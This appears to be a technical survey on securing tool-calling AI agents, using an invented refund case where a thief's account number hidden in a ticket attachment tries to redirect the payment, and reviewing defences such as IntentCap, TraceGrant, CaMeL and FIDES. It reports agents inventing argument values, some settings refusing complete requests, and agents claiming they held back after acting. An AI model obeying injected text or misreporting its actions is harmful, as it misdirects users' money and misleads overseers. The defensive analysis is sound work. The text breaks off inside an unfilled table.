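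Validation still removes a class of errors with little effort. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two ways of collecting tool calls from ten models. The models named a nonexistent tool 34 times when they wrote raw JSON and 3 times when the interface held their output to a schema. Two of the weakest models made all 3 of those errors. Some of the stronger models' low error rates reflect refusals to make a call, not just the effect of the schema.

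Rejecting an invalid call does not ensure that the model will correct it. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a user wanted page 5 of a discussion board, and the model passed 5 as `page_size`, an argument the tool didn't have. The tool rejected the call, and the model tried two other functions before telling the user that the list was unavailable. A runtime that rejects a call should therefore also return to the model the names of the fields the tool accepts.

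In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine language models, each with step-by-step reasoning on and off, as agents with 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. Between 5.5 and 19.7 per cent of the calls contained an invented value, most often a setting or file path that the user had never stated, but at most 0.8 per cent contained a value that broke the schema. A schema validator would therefore have let through almost all of the values these agents invented.

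### Invented values for required fields

Required fields make this problem worse, because a model that has to fill a field may guess a plausible value. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The agent assumed Apple, looked up its symbol and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too, but Apple stayed on the list.

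Tzanis and Klontzas measured how often agents invent a missing value. They wrote 174 requests that each omitted a required value, and gave every model only the request and the tools. Agents invented the value in between 0 and 62.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 108 cases with reasoning off and 54 with reasoning on. The setting with the best overall accuracy still invented the value in 27.6 per cent of cases. Only two settings never did, but they also made no call for 24.3 and 36.5 per cent of complete requests.

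These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and nobody had instructed them to ask for missing values. The scoring counted only a call with the slot left empty as correct, so a model that asked for the value in plain text got no credit. The low scores for correct behaviour, at most 5.7 per cent, are therefore not very informative. The rates at which the models invented values do not depend on that scoring choice.

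Larger commercial models also make this mistake. Liu and colleagues built pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In the pairs about missing parameters, one version contained everything the agent needed and the other lacked a required value. An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the complete version and refused or asked on the incomplete one, so an agent that always acted would score zero. The 17 models passed between 34.2 and 69.4 per cent of these pairs.

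Some of those failures occurred because the agent got the complete version wrong. In pairs where a model handled the complete version correctly, it held back on the other version 36.9 to 76.1 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so even the best model failed in about a quarter of these cases. The category contains fewer than 40 pairs and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from May 2026 or earlier.

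Few other tests measure this error separately. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that one widely used benchmark combines wrong arguments with other errors in a single success score for each call, while another shows them only through the outcome of the whole task. A team that tests its own agent should define invented values and count them separately. *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework, accepts reasonable defaults and correct inferences from context but fails an agent that makes up a value.

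That standard is sensible for a page size or a date format but too lenient for an authority-bearing field. Under it, an agent could take the refund account from the attached message, because that counts as inferring the value from context. The designer should accept a value for such a field only from a source chosen in advance. The next section describes how to choose that source.

### Asking, looking up and blocking

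When a required value is missing, the runtime can look it up, ask a person, or leave the slot empty and block the call. A lookup should usually come first, since it takes no one's time. The instructions in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), a test of agents on series of related tasks, allow the model to work out times from the information it has, but not to guess an identifier, such as a product number, from a name.

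In the invented example, code can fetch the paying account and the customer number from the shop's record of O-9931, so the model never has to write either value. If a lookup finds no match or several, the slot should stay empty. Liao and colleagues apply this rule in their framework, where the model's own choice among several candidates cannot justify an action. A lookup also depends on who can edit the catalogue. If customers could change the paying account on a past order, the thief might be able to change it too.

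If the lookup fails, someone has to ask Dana, and agents seldom do this unprompted. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls, on 48 tasks whose instructions had been partly removed or made vague. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of these runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 per cent in the fourth. Because the harness made such a difference, designers have reason to build the question into the runtime instead of relying on the model to ask.

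*GIST-CMTF* (2026) proposes that the system offer the model a clarification action in place of the outside tool when the goal, an entity or a permission is missing. For example, the agent cannot issue a refund then because issue_refund is not available. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that the clarifying question name the missing fields, ask only for what the next step needs and restate the action that will follow.

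A fixed template is the safest way to word the question. Tzanis and Klontzas build their template from the argument's name and its description in the schema. If a model that had read the attached message worded the question instead, it might produce a request for Dana to "confirm the customer's updated account" with the thief's number filled in, and a busy clerk could easily agree.

The Model Context Protocol has a standard format for such questions. *Elicitation* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, defines two modes. In form mode, a server that provides tools sends a short schema, which the user's application can turn into a form. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, and what the user types there does not pass through the application. Passwords, access tokens and payment credentials must go through URL mode.

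Suppose that the card that paid for O-9931 has expired, and that the shop's server treats the refund tool's destination as optional so that it can ask for it. The exchange would run as follows:

1. The agent calls issue_refund without a destination.
2. The server returns a result that marks the call as needing input. It contains a form and a token that records where the call stopped.
3. The application shows Dana the form and identifies the server that sent it.
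4. Dana fills it in and accepts, declines or closes it.
5. If she accepts, the application repeats the call with her answer and the token, and the server continues.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that in earlier versions the server opened its own request to the application in the middle of the call, and that the July version removed this channel. The protocol's developer guide *input_required* warns that the answers come from the application and that the server should treat them as untrusted until it has validated them. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, has adopted the same two modes.

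The forms are deliberately limited to text, numbers with a minimum and maximum, yes-or-no choices and selections from a list. They cannot contain nested objects such as the refund and customer_change blocks, so the shop could not send its whole task record as one form, but it could ask for the missing fields of one block at a time. A list of the customer's accounts on file would be better than a text box for the refund account, because it would prevent Dana from pasting in a number from the ticket.

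Forms may also contain default values, which applications should fill in before the user sees them. A default phone number saves typing, but a default refund account is risky because Dana may accept it without checking, and the server may have taken it from the ticket. Authority-bearing fields should start empty unless the default comes from a trusted record.

If Dana declines or closes the form, the slot stays empty and the call stays blocked. Liao and colleagues distinguish this case from a call outside the task, which their framework simply denies. When a call fits the task but one of its arguments lacks support, the framework withholds the call and reports which slot, source or derivation is missing, so the agent can look for the value and try again.

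The runtime has to do the blocking because an agent's report that it stopped is unreliable. In 115 runs, Liu and colleagues found agents that claimed to have held back, but in most of these cases the agent had already carried out the action.

### How many fields

A record with too few fields leaves part of the action unspecified, and the result may not reveal the gap. Huang and colleagues ran each task with complete instructions and again with parts missing. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8 per cent of runs, so the problem was obvious. When the restrictions were missing, they completed 77.5 per cent, about the same as with complete instructions. But compliance with the restrictions fell from 98.7 to 4.7 per cent, and no run both completed the task and complied. Because the agents had not been given the restrictions, this drop measures the effect of omitting them, not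 disobedience.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much the success rate would have risen if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions. The estimated gain was 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 when the restrictions were missing, largely because agents seldom asked about limits they had no reason to suspect. Fields that set limits should therefore be mandatory from the start, rather than left for the agent to ask about.

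Having too many fields also causes trouble, because each one adds another chance for the model to invent a value and another point at which the runtime may stop. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid and asks for clarification under a strict policy. It scored 62.5 per cent on complete requests about new loads and 75 per cent on complete requests about new generation. Most of the errors arose because the policy required explicit confirmation of details, such as the type of resource, even when the request was already clear. This was a small test of a single system, but a support desk would soon switch off a tool that behaved this way.

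A schema can have many fields even if the user fills in only a few. The shop's schema has twelve, and Dana supplies only four: the ticket, the order, the amount and which customer detail to change. Her login identifies her as the requester, and company rules set the expiry and the number of uses. The new address comes from the ticket, and the account and customer number come from the order. The record includes an approval reference only if she later approves something.

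A designer can decide whether a field belongs in the record by asking whether changing its value could ever change the runtime's decision about a call. If not, the designer can move the field to a log or remove it.

### Purpose in free text or from a list

By that test, the fields that authorise calls should not include a free-text field for the task's purpose, though many forms have one. An agent can easily fill it with a plausible reason. For the misdirected refund, it might write "customer requested payment to updated account", which repeats the attacker's claim. A program cannot check that sentence against anything, and if a second model judges the reason, the attacker can try to deceive that model too. The text may still help an investigator later, provided that the log records who wrote it.

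A company can define fixed task types, such as "refund for a damaged item" or "address correction", and set the allowed actions, required fields and maximum amount for each. A program can then check each task against the rules for its type. If the wrong type is chosen, the agent can still do only what the company allows for that type.

No published test seems to compare the two designs directly. The nearest evidence is an alternative agent that Tzanis and Klontzas built, which generates no text. Code turns each decision into a multiple-choice question for a model to answer. The options come from the request, the tool's schema and a few fixed rules, along with an option such as "not specified". None of the agent's 10,888 calls contained an invented value. When requests omitted a required value, the agent correctly reported the gap in 86.2 to 93.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model.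 The best version handled 93.9 per cent of the main requests fully correctly, against 91.3 per cent for the best ordinary agent.

An agent can still choose the wrong value from a list. In a handful of cases, the multiple-choice agents replaced a missing value with another value from the request. If the options for Dana's refund included every account number in the ticket, the thief's number would be among them.

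Lists also work poorly for requests that almost fit. When a tool could do the task but couldn't take the kind of input in the request, the multiple-choice agents declined only 57.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with over 97 per cent for requests that no tool covered. A shop that uses task types should expect the same problem with a ticket that resembles a refund for a damaged item but is a dispute between two customers. The shop needs a "none of these" type that lets the agent read the ticket and pass it to a person, but not change anything.

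## Deciding which source may fill each field

Ticket T-4812 contains a delivery address that Dana's agent needs and an account number that it must not use. If the runtime trusted everything in the ticket, the thief could collect the refund, but the agent cannot correct the address unless the runtime trusts some of the ticket. The designer therefore has to decide which source may supply each field's value.

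### Information without authority

That decision rests on Zhou and Zhang's principle that information an agent finds during a task may inform its choices but doesn't give it any new authority. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. The directory entry supplies a detail that the user's grant left open, but adding Bob would widen the grant, which the document has no authority to do.

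Whether a source is suitable depends on the decision. An agent may take facts for a summary from a document and an address from a directory, but it cannot treat either source as approval to release a confidential draft. A user can also authorise a source in advance, within limits. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent may follow instructions from a manager's task list as long as they stay within an agreed set of actions.

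*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents ignore this distinction. Its attacks keep the agent's intended action and change only an argument, such as the recipient of a bank transfer. The researchers ran 144 tasks with and without an attack. With no defence, the attacker's value reached an executed call in 93.06 per cent of the attacked runs. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, sets which sources may support which facts before it examines a call, then traces each argument back to its source. It cut the rate to 9.03 per cent. The source check matters because an attacker who can write the evidence can easily make it support the value. When the researchers removed that check but still required the evidence to support the value, the rate rose to 62.50 per cent.

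Another variant gave each source one fixed level of trust for every purpose. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, at 7.64 per cent, but when there was no attack the agent completed only 59.72 per cent of tasks, compared with 82.64 per cent for the full system. In this test, deciding field by field mainly helped the agent complete more legitimate tasks. However, AuthorityFlow relies on a second language model for these decisions, and with two other models in that role, attacks succeeded 15.28 and 24.31 per cent of the time.

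### One owner for each field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system in which ordinary code makes the final decision. IntentCap sorts everything an agent reads into four sources. Each field belongs to one source, and only that source may fill it.

| Source | Examples | What it may supply |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | the request, selected files, approvals | the goal, the chosen objects, the permitted destinations |
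| Workflow instructions | company policy, manuals, skills (packages of instructions and scripts) | the procedure |
| Tool schemas | tool definitions | the functions available and the scope of their credentials |
| Runtime environment | tool results, files, script output | observed values |

The resulting permission is a lease. It covers one operation on a specified object with specified arguments, and it has an expiry and a limit on the number of uses. IntentCap creates and uses a lease in five steps:

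1. A labeller marks each input by where it entered the system. User messages count as user intent and tool results as runtime environment, whatever they contain.
2. A trusted component, the intent issuer, reads the structured parts of the user's message, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. These set the most that any lease can allow.
3. A language model proposes a lease and fills its fields from the labelled sources.
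4. A deterministic checker, which is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input, confirms that each value came from the field's owner and that the lease stays within the user's authority.
5. If every field passes, the checker deducts one use from the lease and lets the action proceed.

A lease can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. The model may propose fewer destinations or a smaller budget than the user allowed, but it cannot add a destination. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the model completely. The design can tolerate this because the model only makes proposals.

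In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and then report the work in a GitHub repository that the user names. The checker accepts the repository's name only with a witness, a pointer to where the model copied the name from in the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to use an attacker's repository, the checker refuses the call because the request doesn't contain that repository's name. The same rule catches the error if the model accidentally uses a table heading as the repository's name.

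Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four public test sets, including AgentDojo, which plants attacks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The checker accepted nothing unsafe in 3,746 security-sensitive events. In a separate test of legitimate work, IntentCap covered all 3,813 reference actions. When the researchers merged the four sources into one trusted context, the checker accepted 3,593 (94 per cent) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Merging only two sources let through between 43 and 50 per cent in the three pairs they report, so no single boundary accounts for all the protection.

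The 94 per cent figure depends on the mix of test events. Most of them broke rules about sources, so a checker that relies on source labels was bound to fail without them. The figure doesn't predict how many real attacks would succeed.

Zheng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. A replay tests the decision on a fixed event, so it cannot show whether a live agent would finish its task after a refusal. They did not test adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows the defence adjusts to it, and they do not report how much delay the checks add.

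Labelling inputs by position can also fail. If Dana pasted the customer's message into her own request, the thief's account number would arrive in a user message. In such cases, the prototype takes no authority-bearing values from material without a clear record of where it came from. A form with separate fields for the order and the amount would help the shop avoid most of these cases.

The refund account is harder to fit into this scheme. Dana never named an account, and the order record belongs to the runtime environment, which doesn't own destination fields. Zheng and colleagues allow values from other sources in content fields, and in other fields if they come through a selector that the user has authorised. For Dana, the selector could be "the account that paid for O-9931". They mention selectors only in passing, though, and a designer needs to know exactly how a value found during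 the task may fill such a field.

### Filling a slot after the task has started

TraceGrant, the framework by Liao and colleagues, has detailed rules for this. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model drafts a contract from the user's request, and code validates it. For each slot that is still open, the contract fixes which tool may supply the value, what the query must be and what calculation may follow. When a result arrives, the framework admits it as evidence for the slot only if all of these conditions hold:

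1. The task has reached the step that needs this evidence.
2. The result came from the permitted tool.
3. The query matched the contract. For Dana's refund, the agent must have looked up O-9931 and not O-9913.
4. The value has the expected type.
5. The record or field meets any further constraints in the contract, such as a required status.

A result that fails one of these conditions stays in the agent's context, where the model can still read it and reason about it, but the result cannot support an authority-bearing argument. TraceGrant thus turns Zhou and Zhang's principle into a test that code can run.

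When the agent proposes a change, every authority-bearing argument needs a proof. The proof must link the argument to a fixed value in the user's request or an admitted piece of evidence, using only calculations that the contract permits. If Dana had asked for a refund of half the price, the contract could allow code to halve the price in the order record, but it would not allow the model to offer 40 dollars as a reasonable estimate.

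Sometimes a query returns several candidates, as it would if two cards had paid for O-9931. The contract could contain a rule such as "the card that paid the larger part", which code outside the model would apply. The proof would then include the candidates, the rule and the chosen card, so that the decision point could repeat the selection and compare the result. If both cards had paid the same amount, the rule would not produce a unique answer and the slot would stay empty.

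The decision point then evaluates five conditions:

- *H*: the payload comes from outside, lacks the user's explicit authorisation and matches a known risk pattern.
- *M*: the contract permits this tool, object and scope.
- *O*: the call belongs to a step that is currently due.
- *P*: every authority-bearing argument has a valid proof.
- *B*: the call is within the remaining number of uses.

The outcome follows from these values:

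| Outcome | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up approval | *H* | a note for the customer's file contains a script copied from the attachment |
| Allow | ¬*H* ∧ *M* ∧ *O* ∧ *P* ∧ *B* | 40 dollars to the account that paid |
| Missing proof | ¬*H* ∧ *M* ∧ *O* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*P* | 40 dollars to the account in the attached message |
| Deny | anything else | a second refund on O-9931 |

The system responds to the attempted theft as it would to a proof that was missing by accident, so the agent can look up the right account and Dana's refund still goes through. But a reviewer looking for attacks in the logs has to check missing proofs as well as denials.

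For a step-up approval, the user sees the exact tool and arguments through a trusted channel. The approval covers one call, and any change to the arguments requires a new decision. Because the risk pattern comes first in the rule, Dana might have to consider a call that the other conditions would have ruled out anyway. A shop could spare its clerks this work by testing *M*, *O* and *B* first.

Liao and colleagues tested the runtime checks by submitting 82 bad calls directly to the decision point. All the calls matched their schemas, but each had a value from the wrong source, exceeded the task's scope, came out of order or repeated an earlier effect. TraceGrant refused all of them. With the same contract but no runtime checks, it refused only 11.4 per cent. The researchers designed both the calls and the checks, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code works as intended. The drop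 to 11.4 per cent is more informative, because it shows that a good contract offers little protection unless the runtime checks every call against it.

### Tracking data through the whole computation

IntentCap and TraceGrant let the agent's model read untrusted text, but they check the tool calls it proposes. CaMeL and FIDES keep most of that text away from the planning model and track each value from its origin to the tool call. Both use the dual LLM pattern, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits to Willison. In this pattern, the planning model chooses tool calls without seeing untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

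Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It derives the order of steps from the user's request, as Wang and colleagues describe, so outside text cannot add a step. According to Zhou and Zhang, an interpreter then tracks how values depend on one another and checks policies at each tool call. A plan in this style for Dana's task might look like this:

```
order  = read_order("O-9931")
ticket = read_ticket("T-4812")
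issue_refund("O-9931", 40, order.paying_account)
update_customer(order.customer_id, "delivery_address", ticket.new_address)
```

The planning model can write all four lines before any program opens the ticket. The third line takes the account from the order, whatever the attached message contains.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task like this data-independent, because one sequence of calls works for any data the tools might return. In a data-dependent task, the planner must learn something from that data before it can choose the next call. If Dana had asked for a refund only if the customer reported damage, the planner would first have to find out whether the ticket contained such a report.

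Their own system, FIDES, attaches two labels to every value. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When FIDES combines values, the result is trusted only if every input was trusted, and only people who could read all the inputs may read it. The basic rule for a tool call with consequences is

*ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T*

Here *ℓ_f* is the integrity label of the decision to call the tool, *ℓ₁* to *ℓₙ* are the labels of its arguments, ⊔ combines labels as just described, and T means trusted. A single untrusted argument blocks the call.

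Under this rule, an ordinary agent soon has to stop, because once it reads the ticket, its whole context is untrusted, and so is every later call it proposes. FIDES avoids this by replacing each untrusted value with a variable name before the planning model sees it. Trusted values stay visible. The model can pass the variable name to another tool, and the runtime restores the value and its label just before the call. A designer can then set a different rule for each argument. In one example from Costa and colleagues, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the body may contain text from a web search.

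For data-dependent tasks, the planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer, for example to yes or no. FIDES records the restriction in the answer's label, and a policy may then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential call. Costa and colleagues reason that a one-bit answer is unlikely to contain a working injection.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-bit answer can still have large consequences. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" sends the draft out of the company. Dana would face the same danger if the quarantined model were asked, "Has the customer changed the account for refunds?" The restricted format keeps the thief's instructions away from the planner, but the thief could still determine the answer. The designer has to decide which source may answer the question as well as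 how long the answer can be.

The labels trusted and untrusted are also too coarse for Dana's record. The customer may set the delivery address but not the refund account. If the shop marks the customer's input as untrusted, the basic rule blocks the address change. If it marks the input as trusted, a rule that accepts any trusted value also lets the customer choose the refund account. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a value. With this label, the shop could accept an address that only the customer could have written and a refund account that only the payment service could have written.

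Keeping data from the planner prevents the agent from completing some useful tasks. In Costa and colleagues' banking tests, FIDES blocked many tasks in which a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, as its policy requires. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks, but with its policies switched on it completed fewer than half of the tasks that contained no attack.

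### The sources for Dana's record

Suppose that the customer opened ticket T-4812 while logged in to the shop's website. The form had a separate field for a new address, a box for the complaint and a place for attachments. The shop could then assign its fields as follows:

| Field | Only permitted source |
|---|---|
| requester | Dana's login |
| ticket_id, order_id | Dana's request |
| refund amount | Dana's request |
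| refund destination | the paying account in the shop's record of O-9931 |
| customer_id | the customer in the same record |
| customer field to change | Dana's request |
| new_value | the new-address field of T-4812 |
| expires_at, max_uses | company rules |
| approval_ref | the shop's approval system |

The complaint box and the attachments may not fill any field. The agent may still read them, and telling Dana that someone has asked for the refund to go elsewhere would be useful. If the complaint and the form give different addresses, the form's address goes into the record. If the form field is empty, the slot stays empty and the runtime prompts Dana.

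Code should copy the address directly from the form field, because text in the ticket can manipulate even a quarantined model that looks for the address in the complaint. Costa and colleagues describe an email whose instructions make such a model return an empty summary. Tracking would show that a wrong address came from the ticket, but not that the model had picked the thief's sentence over the customer's.

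The table names a particular field in a particular record because "the shop's database", which also contains thousands of other customers' accounts, would be too broad a source. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 cases in which a wrong value came from trusted internal material. In one, a user asks an agent to write to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check based only on provenance accepted all 50 wrong values. Their system, IntentFlow, which also compares each value with what the user authorised, accepted none of them and allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. The researchers gave IntentFlow a correct statement of what the user wanted, so the result doesn't account for mistakes in interpreting the request.

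Requiring every value to appear word for word in the request is safe but too strict. In the same test, this check stopped all 50 wrong values but also refused 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks, because users had referred to a person or service by another name. It would also refuse Dana's task, since her request contains neither the refund account nor the new address. Loose text matching lets wrong values through. IntentFlow's prototype accepts any fragment of the request, so "ager@company.com" passes when the user wrote "manager@company.com". Comparing whole fields avoids this error.

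The form's login shows who typed the address, but not whether that person placed the order. Someone else with an account at the shop could open a ticket, mention O-9931 and enter an address. So before accepting the address, code must confirm that the ticket's account belongs to the customer on the order. This check fits the last of TraceGrant's conditions for admitting evidence.

A value from an untrusted source can also later seem to come from a trusted one, as when an agent saves the thief's account number in a note and then reads it back from the shop's own records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that if a value first appeared in text meant to induce an action, its later appearance in an ordinary tool result gives it no new support. Independent support from the user's request still counts. When a value's origin remains unclear, *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*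 (2026) proposes treating every authority-bearing value as untrusted.

Once code has filled a field from the right source, the runtime should require later calls to use that value. *ToolFence* (2026), another framework for checking tool calls, fixes each sensitive argument to one verified value for one use. Dana's agent could then read any number of persuasive messages between looking up the order and issuing the refund, but it couldn't change the refund's destination.

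### When the trusted record is wrong

The paying account in the record of O-9931 could itself belong to the thief. A dishonest employee may have changed it, or an attacker may have found a flaw in the shop's website. The amount would still come from Dana and the destination from the right field of the right order, so every check in the table would pass and the thief would receive 40 dollars.

Liao and colleagues encountered this problem when they attacked their own framework, TraceGrant. They chose 100 high-risk cases from AgentDojo and wrote attacks with full knowledge of how the framework works. Two attacks succeeded, both through poisoned files. In one, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had put a different account number and an amount of 250 into the bill. The user had named that file, so TraceGrant admitted its contents as evidence and the agent paid the attacker.

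The other case combined a poisoned file with a gap in the contract. The user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord, and the attacker had added a new account to the notice. The contract required proofs for the payment's identifier and amount but not for its recipient, which was an optional argument of the tool. The agent changed the recipient along with the amount. A designer can prevent such gaps by requiring a proof for every authority-bearing argument in a call, including optional arguments.

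Two failures in 100 is a good result, but it is weak evidence about poisoned records in particular. In 47 of the cases, the agent never reached a high-risk tool, partly because of how the model happened to respond. The checks on evidence and task steps explicitly refused a call in only 12. Most of the attacks also targeted other parts of the framework. If an attacker can write to the field that the contract trusts, the attacks' success rate could be far higher.

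The other designs also depend on assumptions about their trusted data:

| Design | What it assumes | Result if the account in O-9931 is false |
|---|---|---|
| IntentCap | an attacker may control tool results but not the user's structured selections | no effect if Dana names the account herself; a selector that points to the order returns the thief's account |
| TraceGrant | the evidence fields are authentic | the thief is paid |
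| FIDES | the labels are correct | the thief is paid if the record has a trusted label; otherwise the refund stops |
| AuthorityFlow | an attacker cannot change protected records | outside the threats it covers |
| IntentFlow | its hand-made directory of names is correct | the thief is paid if the account comes from that directory |

CaMeL would have the same problem as FIDES if its policy let the order record fill the destination, because tracking establishes where a value came from, not whether it is true. IntentCap avoids the problem only by making Dana find the account number herself, and she would probably look for it in the same order record.

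The FIDES row depends heavily on who assigns the labels. Costa and colleagues treat a company's own database as trusted when describing likely threats. For their tests, they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, and FIDES stopped every attack in the set when its policies were switched on. A real company has no list of future attacks, so it has to label each field based on who can write to it.

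The shop can make that judgement by listing every person and program able to change the payment account. If only the payment service can change it, a thief has to break into that service to redirect a refund. If support clerks can edit it, any of them could redirect one. The task schema keeps the agent off this list by excluding the payment account from the details that update_customer may change.

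Liao and colleagues suggest four further protections: authenticating individual fields, comparing independent sources, applying domain-specific rules, and asking the user to confirm critical changes. For refunds, the shop could check the order against the payment service's record of the original transaction and stop if they differ. A thief would then have to change two systems run by different companies. If the account on the order had changed since the purchase, the runtime could show Dana both versions and ask her to resolve the difference.

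The delivery address has no such second record, because only the customer knows where they have moved. A thief with the customer's password can enter an address that will pass every check described here. The shop's best protection is to notify the customer at the email address already on file and hold parcels for a day or two, so the customer has time to object.

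## Turning the task record into permissions

Dana's record can't stop a bad call by itself, even when every field comes from the right source. A person or program must first derive permissions from it that the runtime can compare with a call's tool and argument values. If that step turns "40 dollars on O-9931" into "may issue refunds", the permission loses the record's limits on amount and order.

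### Permissions for the length of a task

Task-based access control attaches permissions to a piece of work and withdraws them when the work ends. A clerk, for example, could refund only the order on the current ticket, and only until that ticket closes. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) traces the approach to a 1997 paper by Thomas and Sandhu on authorisation in enterprises.

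Fleming and colleagues restate the model for agents using two functions. For a task *t*, τ_tools(*t*) is the set of tools the task needs. For each of those tools *s*, τ_trans(*t*, *s*) is the set of transactions the task needs on it, such as read, write or execute. The permission set contains every resulting pair:

*Π = { (s, x) : s ∈ τ_tools(t), x ∈ τ_trans(t, s) }*

A service grants Π when the task starts, and the grant lapses when the task ends. For Dana's invented task, the set is:

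```
(read_ticket,     read)
(read_order,      read)
(update_customer, write)
(issue_refund,    execute)
```

This set contains everything the agent can do. If a customer had only asked where a parcel was, the agent could only read the ticket and the order, so no hidden message could cause a refund. But Dana's task needs all four tools, and the pair (issue_refund, execute) allows a refund for any order, amount and account.

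*Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the same criticism of OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password. An OAuth permission, called a scope, specifies an operation, such as starting a money transfer, but not the recipient or the amount. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes task scoping, which limits an agent's actions, from resource scoping, and argues that an agent needs both.

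Dana's record supplies the missing limits. Adding them to each pair gives permissions that the runtime can use:

| Tool | Condition on the arguments | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | ticket_id is T-4812 | any number until expiry |
| read_order | order_id is O-9931 | any number until expiry |
| update_customer | customer_id is the customer on O-9931, field is delivery_address, new_value is the new-address field of T-4812 | one |
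| issue_refund | order_id is O-9931, amount is at most 40, destination is the account that paid for O-9931 | one |

If a value in the record is still null, as the paying account is at the start, the permission contains a description of the value until code looks it up.

Surapani and colleagues would also limit how much of a tool's output reaches the model. In Dana's case, code copies the paying account into the refund, so the runtime could remove the account number from the order before the model reads it.

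In the traditional design, the granting service looks up a task's permissions in a fixed database of known tasks. Fleming and colleagues point out that this fails when an agent proposes a task that nobody foresaw. The alternatives differ in who or what writes the missing database entry.

### Rules written by an operator

A company with a short list of task types can have a person write the rule for each type. For refunds, the shop's rule might allow one call to issue_refund if the order matches the record, the amount is within both the record's limit and the company's, and the money goes back to the account used for payment. Code then fills in the values for each task.

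*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) takes this approach with ScopeGate, a program that checks tool calls against settings the model cannot change. An operator writes the list of tools, the allowed values and the maximum amounts. In the main example, the only allowed payout account is the merchant's own. Each order at Dana's shop has its own paying account, so the shop could not list its refund accounts this way. Its rule has to refer to the order record.

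This method requires trusting the operator, everyone who can edit the settings, and any record that a rule points to. The shop will probably hear about a wrong rule only if the rule is too strict, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) add in *MiniScope* that writing correct policies takes security expertise, and that policies fixed in advance often don't fit tasks that change as the agent works.

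Operators can also write rules about combinations of permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes deriving permissions from three sources: a ceiling for each role, a classifier that identifies the task, and a list of permissions that no task may combine. The shop could use that list to forbid any task from both changing a payment account and issuing a refund, which would block the two-step theft even if the classifier chose the wrong task type.

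### Matching tools to the task

Cisco's researchers let a model decide whether each requested tool suits the task. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, place a monitoring layer around the agent's application and work in three steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes a short description of what the user wants.
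2. When the agent requests a tool, a model compares that description with the tool's name and description, and answers yes or no.
3. An authorisation server grants or refuses access to that tool.

Five further checks, written in ordinary code, look for tampering by the application that runs the agent. They confirm that:

- the tool descriptions shown to the model are the ones the server supplied
- the model did request a call
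- the application is calling the tool that the model named
- the argument values are the ones the model wrote
- the tool's result reaches the model unaltered.

None of this would stop the theft from Dana's shop. The model's own tool call contains the thief's account number, so the application doesn't have to tamper with anything. The matcher would allow the call because issue_refund fits a request for a refund, and it never sees the account number. El Helou and colleagues acknowledge that several of the code checks assume an uncompromised model, and they rely on the matcher when that assumption fails. The matcher can catch a call to an unrelated tool, but not a wrong value in a call to the right tool.

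They tested the matcher on three sets of examples. ASTRA contains 935 test cases, each pairing a written task with a tool from one of 12 business servers. The Augmented set has 3,242 conversations of up to ten messages, many with distracting details that a model added. The Multi-Agent set has 1,870 conversations in which models played the user, the assistant and the tools. In its unsuitable cases, the assistant had a hidden instruction to call an unrelated tool while appearing to help.

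The table gives two error rates for each model: the share of unsuitable tools it allowed and the share of suitable tools it blocked.

| Model | ASTRA | Augmented, several turns | Multi-Agent, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
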